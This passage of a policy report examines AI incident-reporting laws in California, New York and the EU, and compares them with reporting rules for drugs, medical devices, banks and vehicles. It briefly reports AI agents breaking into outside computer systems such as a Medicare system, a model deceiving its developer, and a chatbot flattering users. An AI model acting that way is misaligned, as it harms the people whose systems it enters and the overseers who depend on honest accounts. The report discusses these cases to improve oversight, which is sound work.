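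### Letting a federal report satisfy the states

California and New York laws both include a partial solution called deemed compliance, which lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has approved. The developer must tell the state office that it intends to do this. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. A developer that chooses this route violates the state act if it fails to meet the standard, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer.

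In the triage example, a suitable federal standard could replace the developer's four notices in California and New York with one federal report and a copy to DIGIT. The developer would still have to file the Illinois and EU notices unless those rules had similar provisions.

For now the option has little practical value, because Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier AI. CIRCIA probably can't substitute for one. Its 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief trigger match New York's, but it covers attacks on computer systems, so it would not require a report of the triage failure, which involved no break-in. The state acts also accept only federal standards, so a report to New York or the EU doesn't count in California.

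New York requires a developer using a federal standard to send the state office a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities, according to the New York State Senate. California doesn't, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal database, and the approved federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California either. A developer could comply with California's law without the state learning of an incident. The Office of Emergency Services would also have less to include in its yearly public summary, which covers only the incidents it has reviewed. California should require a copy too, since doing so costs almost nothing.

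California's act removes one possible source of duplication. The Assembly committee noted that the act prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules for frontier models.

### When a weaker rule replaces a stricter one

Deemed compliance is safe only if the federal rule is about as demanding as the state's. Both acts require federal standards to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own, and both offices must withdraw approval if the standards no longer are. A federal deadline of 15 days should fail this test in New York, where the limit is 72 hours. But neither act says how large a difference is acceptable, so a state office under pressure to simplify reporting could approve a weaker federal standard.

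If the Medicare break-in had been reportable, California's deadline would have fallen 12 days after New York's. Such a delay matters if an AI agent has found a weakness that other agents could also use.

A narrower definition would do more harm than a longer deadline, because some incidents would never be reported. Suppose a federal rule covered deaths but not injuries. The acts treat a developer as compliant "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. That phrase could mean that developers must still report injuries to the state, or that the federal rule replaces the state's list entirely. A state office could settle the question by stating which reading applies when it approves a standard.

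Congress could also override the state laws without requiring the federal rules to be equivalent, and the public would then lose whatever the federal rules left out.

### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single website for several kinds of incident report, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Companies would submit their information there, and the system would pass it to the right authorities. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, the proposal covered five EU laws, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and the resilience of banks. It did not cover the AI Act.

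Italy, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden objected to an EU reporting website, according to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*. They agreed that reporting should be simpler, but argued that the website would add another layer on top of national systems that already worked. They said most companies that had to report operated mainly in one country, and they feared that a central store of information about weaknesses in all 27 member states would attract attackers.

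The security argument is good, as it was when trade associations raised it about California's confidential summaries. The argument about national companies doesn't apply to frontier developers, because they usually sell in every member state.

The Council, which represents the governments, accepted the objections. Its position of October 21, 2026 replaces the single website with a national entry point in each country, supported by an EU information point, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that the text has clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. The plan is not yet law, and according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own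 position.

Under the Council's version, an Italian bank with incidents only in Italy could file several reports through one portal, but a company with incidents in five countries might still need more than one portal. Neither version would clearly help the developer in the triage example, because its report goes to the AI Office under a law that was not on the Commission's list.

The Council also wants to reduce the number of reports. Companies would have to report a personal data breach to regulators only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and they would have 96 hours instead of the current 72. This would save effort, but regulators would get less information and get it later. Sharing one report between agencies doesn't have that drawback.

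### Forwarding reports between agencies

In the third approach, government agencies share reports with each other. Under CIRCIA, a company can skip its report to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. CISA has said it wants to use this exception so that financial firms can satisfy both sets of rules with one report.

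The exception's usefulness depends on the agencies' agreements to share reports. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found in 2024 that DHS considered sharing reports between agencies one of its main challenges. If the first agency's rule allows more time or requires less information than CISA's, CISA gets a later or less detailed report.

The state AI laws let officials forward reports to other authorities, but this doesn't reduce the developer's work, because the developer must still file everywhere the law requires. California's list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign governments, while New York can pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include them. Forwarding can help other authorities learn of an incident sooner, but only if officials choose to do it.

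Forwarding can also make a company more nervous about reporting, because it might trust New York to keep a report confidential but be less sure about the next recipient. New York exempts forwarded reports from its public-records law, but a federal agency or another state would apply its own disclosure rules. New York's office may weigh trade secrets and security before it shares a report, and California's officials must do so.

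A related idea in the CIRCIA proposal could suit AI better. When one attack on a service provider affects many of its customers in a similar way, the provider could file a single report for all of them, with their permission. The customers would remain legally responsible for the report's accuracy. In the triage example, a similar rule would let the model's developer report for the German software company and hospital, which know much less about why the model failed.

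### Do shared reports save effort?

There is little evidence that any of these arrangements has reduced companies' work, mainly because hardly anyone has used them. California and New York have no federal AI law to recognize, the EU is still negotiating its entry points, and CIRCIA's exception will start only with the final rule. The Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. CISA expects group reports to reduce the burden but gives no figure.

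The American record since 2023 is discouraging. GAO found that efforts to align cybersecurity rules had made limited progress. By May 2026, DHS had not reported whether it had carried out its own eight recommendations. An interagency forum that had discussed the problem had been inactive since late 2024. In a strategy published in March 2026, the White House promised to streamline the rules, but by July it had not said which agencies would do the work.

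Judging by CISA's estimate, a shared portal would probably save little time, because it mostly speeds up submitting reports, which is a small part of the total. Common definitions and deadlines might save more, because they would also reduce the time spent learning the rules and deciding whether each one applies. California, Illinois and New York have already achieved much of this by using similar wording, though they still require separate reports.

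From January 2027, the same developers will have to report incidents to three states, often using nearly the same text. To measure the extra work this still takes, New York's DIGIT could ask each developer how many hours the second and third reports took.

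## Why have firms in other industries reported late, too little or too much?

Writing a report takes a large company very little effort, so effort alone can't explain why firms in other industries have so often filed late or not at all. The consequences of reporting usually matter more. Regulators can punish firms for not reporting, but heavy penalties may lead firms to report almost everything.

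### When silence is cheaper

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained the basic logic of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is $100 and the authorities catch one offender in ten. An offender who keeps quiet pays $10 on average. If the authorities charge anyone who confesses slightly less than $10, offenders have a reason to confess. Breaking the rule still costs them about as much, and the authorities no longer have to investigate those who confessed.

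A company that has had an incident faces a similar choice. If it considers only money, it will report when

b + s < p(s + F)

Here b is the cost of filing the report and s is the loss that follows disclosure, such as lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. The variable p is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and F is the extra penalty for having concealed it. The left side is the cost of reporting. The right side is the average cost of silence, because a silent company loses s and F only if someone finds out.

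The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for an incident that would cost the company $20 million once it became known.

| Situation | Filing cost | Loss after reporting | Loss after exposure | Extra penalty | Company reports if chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Small penalty, filing cost halved | 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 95.5% |
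| Large penalty | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 28.7% |
| Large penalty, filing cost halved | 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 28.6% |
| Small penalty, smaller loss for companies that report | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 48.1% |
| No penalty | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Never reports |

With a $1 million penalty, the company reports only if it thinks exposure is almost certain. With a $50 million penalty, it reports if it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 29%. Halving the filing cost changes either threshold by a fraction of a percentage point, so a shorter form would make almost no difference to whether the company reports an incident this serious.

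Protection works much better when only companies that report receive it. If a rule halved their loss but left companies that hid an incident facing the full $20 million, the chance of exposure needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from 96% to 48%, even with the small penalty. This is a form of Kaplow and Shavell's discount for confession.

The small penalty in the table is California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and the last row represents smaller frontier developers, which face no fine under that law. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion, and at that level a 1.3% chance of exposure would be enough to make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

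The formula simplifies how real companies decide. They can only guess at the chance of exposure, and many people report because they think they should. A company that someone else exposes also looks dishonest, so the penalty for concealment is larger than the fine. But the formula helps explain late reports. If lateness brings little punishment, a company can wait to see whether anyone notices and file only once exposure looks likely.

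### How heavy fines can make reports useless

Firms may also report too much to protect themselves. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this defensive over-reporting among American banks, which since 1996 have had to file a suspicious activity report when they think a customer may be laundering money. Regulators fine banks for missing cases but not for reporting innocent customers.

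In the model, a bank checks a transfer, gets an imperfect signal about whether it is criminal, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong the bank's suspicion was. It investigates, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

In a made-up example of what happens as the fine rises, ten of a bank's 100 transfers are criminal, and its checks are right 90% of the time. Nine of the criminal transfers look suspicious, and so do nine of the 90 legal ones. If the bank reports only those, investigators get 18 reports, half of them correct.

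The bank still has 82 transfers that look clean, one of which is criminal. Suppose each report costs the bank $100, and investigators uncover 5% of unreported laundering. The chance that any one clean-looking transfer leads to a fine is then about 1 in 1,640. If the fine exceeds $164,000, the bank saves money by reporting all 82. Investigators then get 100 reports, ten of them correct. They learn nothing from these reports, because they already knew that about a tenth of transfers were criminal.

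A very low fine also fails. If checking a transfer costs $50, the bank won't do it unless the fine is above about $15,000. Prosecutions rise with fines up to a point and then fall. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the theory that tax revenue falls when rates get too high.

Cheaper reporting can make over-reporting worse. If software cut the cost of a report in this example from $100 to $10, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $16,400, instead of $164,000. Takáts therefore suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also proposed lower fines and a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records.

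A bank loses little by filing a suspicious activity report because the report is about a customer, whereas an AI developer reports on itself. The same developer could therefore have good reason to hide a serious incident and over-report trivial ones. If reporting a minor event costs $1,000 and causes no further loss, a $1 million penalty makes filing worthwhile when the chance of being punished for not reporting exceeds 0.1%.

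### Injuries that doctors and hospitals left out

Drug regulators rely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to tell them about side effects. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study had looked intensively for side effects and then estimated what share had never reached the official reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ran from 82% to 98%.

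Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. Among 19 studies of particular severe reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. A Canadian study found that the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction. Reporting rates can be much higher. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

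The 94% figure is a poor guide to how companies behave because it describes busy clinicians who mostly report voluntarily, face no fine for failing to report, and have no legal department to remind them. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that the earlier review they were updating found under-reporting to be closely linked to what health professionals knew and thought about reporting.

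Hospitals are a closer comparison, because US law requires them to report some injuries and they employ staff to track them. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice tested how well hospitals track harm to patients. Each time, the office identified patients harmed during their care in a national sample from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, then checked whether each hospital's own system had recorded the harm.

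Hospital incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of patient harm events, according to HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. A follow-up that year found that state rules required hospitals to report 35 of 293 harm events to state governments, but hospitals had reported only three.

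The second study covered 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events among them. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. They had missed 49% and captured 35%, and the rest were unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reported that for nearly half of the missed events, staff did not think the patient had been harmed. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

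The most useful finding for AI laws is that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 captured events that fell under a federal or state reporting rule, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Hospitals had captured 94 events in total. They had reported four of the nine events they were required to report to a federal infection-tracking system and one of the eight they were required to report to states (two events fell under both rules). The events they did not report to states included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm.

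Hospitals that don't routinely report infections can lose 1% of their Medicare payments, so a lack of penalties doesn't fully explain the low numbers. When investigators asked about the missing reports, hospitals either wrongly believed the infections did not meet the criteria or couldn't tell whether they had reported them. One hospital had decided that a patient already had an infection on arrival, when it had developed more than three days after admission.

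The reporting inequality leaves out failures to report that happen because staff don't recognize an event as reportable. A company can't weigh the consequences of staying silent about such an event, so a higher fine may do little. Clearer definitions and better internal records would probably help more.

The sample is small, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" answers as unreported, so the true reporting rate could be higher than five in 15. But HHS OIG measured reporting only for events that hospitals had already noticed, which should have been easy to report.

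### Device reports that came late or stayed out of sight

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. These reports are the best evidence on lateness because the rule applies to companies and the reports are dated. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and compares the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

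| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

In its press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group said that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total seems to include reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, are known to be late. Manufacturers also supplied the starting dates themselves, so a company that recorded a date later than the true one would look more punctual than it was.

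Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old. Delays this long suggest that companies either failed to recognize the events as reportable or let a backlog build up. Slow paperwork is less likely to be the main cause, because most of the reports would then have missed the deadline by only days or weeks. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

BD, one of the manufacturers with the most late reports, attributed them to a search of old records. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, that after an inspection in March 2020 the company searched two million service records going back to 2018 and reported what it found. If that is right, some of the late reports in the data came from a company correcting its own mistakes. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in through a similar search, which also led to a very late notice. A regulator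 that punishes every late report equally would discourage searches like these.

Other delays are harder to defend. Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA, according to a newspaper investigation that MedTech Dive cites. It recalled more than 15 million machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The *BMJ* study recommends that the FDA send warning letters and take further action against late filers. It argues that the deadline is feasible, since most reports arrive on time.

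In another case, manufacturers reported on time but patients couldn't see the reports. From 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers send it quarterly summaries of certain problems instead of filing individual reports to its public database. It granted 108 of these exemptions. By the time it closed the programme in June 2019, it had received more than six million reports through them, according to MedTech Dive.

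Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* reported in 2019 that the FDA wanted to review well-known risks more efficiently, which was a sensible aim. Companies also had less to file. But doctors who searched the public database got a badly misleading picture. It had received only 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 had gone through the summary programme, according to Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. One surgeon who had seen a stapler fail surveyed leading colleagues, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew someone who had.

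Publishing the summaries would have avoided most of the damage, because grouping similar events didn't by itself hide them. The FDA started toward this in 2017, when it told the manufacturers that kept their exemptions to file quarterly reports in the public database. But it still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the hidden channel in the first nine months of 2018.

### Banks and data breaches

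American banks did roughly what Takáts's model predicts. Fines for money-laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002 FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for failures to file, and in 2004 it imposed $35 million. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

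In 2005 FinCEN warned that financial institutions increasingly believed the way to avoid trouble was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". FinCEN expected law enforcement to suffer if the trend continued.

The numbers are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Prosecutions started falling three years before FinCEN issued its first fine for not filing reports, and investigators may have shifted their attention to terrorism after 2001. Takáts also counted only cases in which money laundering was the most serious charge, so the count leaves out cases where a report helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug dealing.

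Evidence from Italy goes against the crying-wolf theory. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up with action, and the extra reports were not all low-quality.

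One explanation is that inspectors look at how a bank decides what to report, while a fine for a single missed case only gives the bank a reason to miss nothing. The Dutch system relied more on informal cooperation and less on penalties, and the number of reports there fell while their quality improved. Whether strict oversight produces too many reports therefore depends on whether regulators pay attention to bad reports as well as missing ones.

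Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has the same one-sided penalty. Since May 2018, organizations have had 72 hours to report a breach of personal data unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but there is no fine for an unnecessary report. In *GDPR: One year on* (2019), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office counted about 14,000 reports in the law's first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. Of the more than 12,000 cases it had closed, only about 17.5% required the organization to take action.

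Reports were bound to rise, because most organizations previously had no general duty to report. A report that needs no further action can also be proper, if the organization has already fixed the problem. Calls to the office's breach line were stronger evidence of over-reporting. A deputy commissioner said in September 2018 that the line was getting about 500 calls a week, and that in roughly a third of them the caller decided, after talking to staff, that the breach did not need reporting. Some organizations were reporting everything because they thought they had to, or to protect themselves.

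That telephone line was a low-effort remedy because staff could turn away a doubtful report in a short conversation, before anyone had to write or read it. It also loses less information than the EU's plan to limit the reporting duty to high-risk breaches.

### Does a duty to report discourage testing?

Companies can't report what they don't know, so a reporting law may give them a reason not to find out. The chemical industry shows how much companies may already know.

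Since the 1970s, the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly when they obtain information suggesting that a substance poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 1991 the EPA suspected that many had not done so and offered a partial amnesty. Companies that searched their files and handed over old studies would pay $15,000 for each study about effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. Normally, they could be fined up to $25,000 per violation per day.

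Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. This was Kaplow and Shavell's discount in practice, and it worked very quickly where years of ordinary penalties had not. But the total probably overstates the number that companies should have reported earlier. A company reached the $1 million cap after 167 animal studies and could then add any number of doubtful ones for free, so large firms had good reason to submit everything they had.

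Companies did not report everything under the amnesty. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

These companies had at least run the studies. The law required them to report what they learned but generally did not require them to test a chemical before selling it, so a company that never looked for a risk did not break any reporting rule. The EPA usually needed evidence of possible danger or wide exposure before it could order tests.

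The earlier example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the chance of exposure is 30% and the penalty for concealment is $50 million. A company that knows about a danger will report it and lose $20.1 million, because silence would cost $21 million on average. A company that never ran the test has nothing to report or conceal, so it can expect to lose only $6 million (30% of $20 million), about $14 million less than the company that knows.

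With the $1 million penalty, that advantage almost disappears, since a company that knew about the danger would keep quiet and expect to lose $6.3 million. So a larger penalty makes companies report more of what they know but also gives them more reason to avoid learning about dangers. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reached a similar conclusion in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, companies gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about bad results. This difference disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless.

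Companies often have other reasons to look for faults. They can't repair a fault they don't know about, and a court may decide that they should have looked for it. There is also little direct evidence that companies avoid tests because of reporting laws, partly because a test that nobody ran leaves no record.

AI developers are under fairly strong pressure to test their models. They need to know what the models can do in order to sell them, and an agent that ignores its limits is a danger to its own developer. The pressure is weaker for optional work, such as searching old logs for incidents that nobody has complained about. California's lawsuit cites the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI disclosed to investigators, and a competitor that had not searched its logs would have had fewer to disclose.

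The obvious remedy is to make the search itself compulsory. The state acts do this only partly, because they let large developers choose how thoroughly to search.

### What carries over to AI developers

Fear of disclosure is the reason that applies most strongly to frontier AI developers. They report on their own products to governments that may sue them, and they compete for customers who care about safety. The effort of reporting should deter them far less than it deters busy doctors.

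Some AI incidents are much more likely to be exposed than others. When an agent breaks into another organization's computers, the victim may notice and go public, as Hugging Face did. When a model deceives its developer inside the company's own systems, only employees are likely to know. If the chance of exposure in such a case were 1%, the penalty in the earlier example would have to be about $2 billion for reporting to be cheaper than not reporting. No state fine is close to that large, so regulators would need whistleblowers or their own checks to learn about these cases.

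OpenAI's handling of the German wiki case suggests that AI developers also share hospitals' confusion about definitions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has settled whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or many. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. Automated monitoring won't settle these questions on its own. In one study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

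A flood of useless reports is much less of a danger in AI, at least under the current laws. Even if five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the state would receive about eight a week, and a small office could read them all. Its staff could also call a developer to ask how worried it was about an incident, which the government can't do in Takáts's model. Lawmakers can therefore widen the narrow American definitions more safely than the experience of banks might suggest.

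The danger would return if a law covered every alert from automated monitoring, since developers run agents billions of times. Some threshold is unavoidable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert advice behind SB 53, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommended mechanisms for changing them over time.

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator could follow up with each one individually, much as the FDA could improve its figures considerably by dealing with three late manufacturers. But the small number also makes underreporting harder to spot. The FDA has more than 3,000 manufacturers to compare, so one that reports unusually little may stand out. With five or ten frontier developers, each building different models and using them differently, a regulator can't tell from the numbers alone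 whether a company that reports nothing is careful, lucky, inattentive or dishonest.

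## Do standard templates produce better reports?

Standard templates make reports easier to compare and help companies include facts they might otherwise leave out. There is little evidence that templates lead companies to file reports they would rather not file, and a completed form can still explain very little. Much depends on what the form covers, and the AI forms written so far differ widely.

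### What the AI forms ask for

California and New York require four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. According to the New York State Senate, members of the public can report through the same channel, which may explain why the list is so short.

Neither state's list includes the model's name. A developer with several frontier models could complete every item without identifying the one that failed, although most would presumably name it in the statement. The lists also omit the date the company learned of the incident. The reporting deadline is counted from that date, so an official reading only the form couldn't tell whether it had arrived on time. Both laws set out what the form must include, so the state offices could probably add these two items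 without new legislation.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form that is much longer. It has 47 boxes for names and contact details, in four sets, though few reports would need them all. A single box covers what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. The form seems to have been adapted from one for physical products, because it has boxes for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, and one field still refers to the "manufacturer".

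The draft also has a box for the number of users affected. In the earlier example of faulty triage software, the users are doctors and nurses, so an accurate answer could leave out every injured patient. But the draft does record the dates when the company detected the incident and realized it had to report it. A regulator could use those dates to measure late reporting, much as researchers did for medical devices.

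The Commission's form for general-purpose models is the most useful for finding causes. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the form's fields match the information signatories promise to provide under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code lists nine items, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. Companies must also record which of these facts they don't yet have. The law firm act legal's commentary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, criticizes the form for not showing whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

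The fourth form comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and any government can adopt it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 fields from 88 candidates, which came from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Only seven fields are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

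A report could therefore meet the OECD's minimum without a date, a country or the name of the AI system. That is reasonable for a form that a patient or journalist might fill in, but a developer should know which version of its own model was running. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want more information from people with privileged access.

The table compares the fields that matter most for understanding an incident. The column for general-purpose models follows the Code's list.

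| Information | California and New York | EU draft, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system version | No | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Date the company found out | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chain of events | Short statement | General description | Yes | General description |
| Inputs and outputs | No | No | Yes | Optional, as steps to reproduce the incident |
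| Safeguards active at the time | No | No | Only those that failed or that someone got around | No |
| Logs | No | No | Description of the available evidence | Supporting material of any kind |
| Cause | No | Yes | Yes | System's role, chosen from a list |
| Related near misses | No | No | Yes, if they form a pattern | Reportable separately, as hazards |
| Internal use of the model | Yes | No | No | No |

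No form requires companies to list which safeguards were switched on. The EU's general-purpose form comes closest, but a company that ran a model with its monitoring switched off could truthfully write on it that no safeguard had failed.

### Why the version number is not enough

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups: how developers built the system, the situation it was working in, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. Several causes often combine.

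In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The underlying model may not have changed, so a form that recorded only its version would have missed the cause.

A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. A report form with a single field for "cause" would have been a poor fit for an incident with several interacting causes.

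Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it could use. They separate what belongs in the report from what developers should keep and hand over on request. This makes sense for logs, which can be very large and contain users' private information, so a form needs only a checkbox confirming that the company has preserved them.

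How much of this an incident report needs depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven choices that define a reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether reports should explain causes or only identify events that deserve an investigation.

California's four items are adequate for alerting officials to an incident. Officials would have learned from a report on the Medicare break-in that an internal agent had entered a government system in Australia, and they could have phoned OpenAI for more details. But an official who wanted to know whether three companies had suffered the same failure would learn little from three short statements, each written differently.

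### Templates for drugs, banks and cars

Drug companies and regulators exchange reports of side effects in a format called E2B, which they have developed together since the 1990s through the International Council for Harmonisation. Each report has coded fields, including standard medical terms for each reaction, and a written account of the case. The shared codes help the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme pool millions of reports in a database called VigiBase and search for drugs that appear unusually often with a particular reaction.

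The shared format, E2B, did not make the reports complete. In *vigiGrade*, Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2014) checked whether reports that reached VigiBase between 2007 and early 2012 included details such as the patient's age, the dose and the time before the reaction started. Only 13% were well documented. The share was 11% for E2B reports and 22% for reports in an older format, but 29% for E2B reports entered through VigiFlow, a reporting system the programme offers to national agencies. Countries with different systems also differ in other ways, so the format probably didn't cause the whole gap. The large spread within E2B suggests that how an agency collects a report matters more than the format it uses to send it.

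In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published a similar standard, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It lets banks describe cyberattacks and other operational failures to different authorities in the same terms. FIRE is voluntary, and about half of its roughly 100 fields are optional. That flexibility makes it easier to adopt, but two regulators using it could still collect different facts. FIRE is too new to show whether it improves reports.

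The closest precedent for AI developers is a US order on vehicle crashes, because it makes companies report on their own software. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems to report certain crashes on a standard form. It publishes the data for download.

NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, counted 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems in a little over ten months. Teslas accounted for 273 of them. But Teslas send crash data to the company automatically and many other cars do not, so the count partly reflected how much each manufacturer knew about crashes. Companies could not fill in a standard form with facts they had not collected, and only 98 of the 392 reports had information on injuries.

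NHTSA also let companies mark the written narrative as confidential, and Tesla did so routinely. The public files on its crashes included the type of road, the weather and the car's speed, but had a redaction notice in place of the company's description of what happened. NHTSA could still read the full text.

Even the regulator's copy could be incomplete. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA left out that the car had then dragged her along the road, although the form had a space for that information. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

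NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because a vehicle needed towing, or a robotaxi crash that caused less than $1,000 in damage. They also have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. This reduced the paperwork, but it also means a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 doesn't show that the cars became safer. Researchers can partly correct for the change because the older reports have a coded field for towing. They couldn't do this with the narratives alone, many of which are redacted.

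### Easier forms in hospitals

Hospitals have tested more directly whether easier reporting brings in more reports. *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans et al., 2007) compared ten hospital units in South Australia that received a new reporting system with ten that did not. The system included a one-page form, a telephone line, staff training and more feedback on what happened to reports.

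On the wards, the number of reports per 10,000 bed days rose by about 60 more than in the comparison units. For a full 30-bed ward, that is a little over one extra report a week. In emergency departments, reports rose by about 40 per 10,000 visits. Doctors there, who had rarely reported anything before, also filed more.

Staff clearly preferred the short form, filing about 1,000 reports with it and about 260 by telephone. But the units received all the changes together, so the study can't show whether the form, the training or the feedback made the difference. The researchers also didn't assign units at random. A Cochrane review, *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli and colleagues, 2012), found only four studies that met its standards and found those too weak to guide practice.

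A randomized trial in Portugal suggests that training can greatly increase reporting without any redesign of the form. Figueiras and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, found that doctors offered a short educational session reported about ten times as many adverse drug reactions as other doctors, though much of the effect faded within months.

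Training and feedback would probably improve AI developers' reports more than a shorter form would. New York's DIGIT could publish worked examples of reportable events and tell developers what it did with their reports.

### A checklist for capability reports

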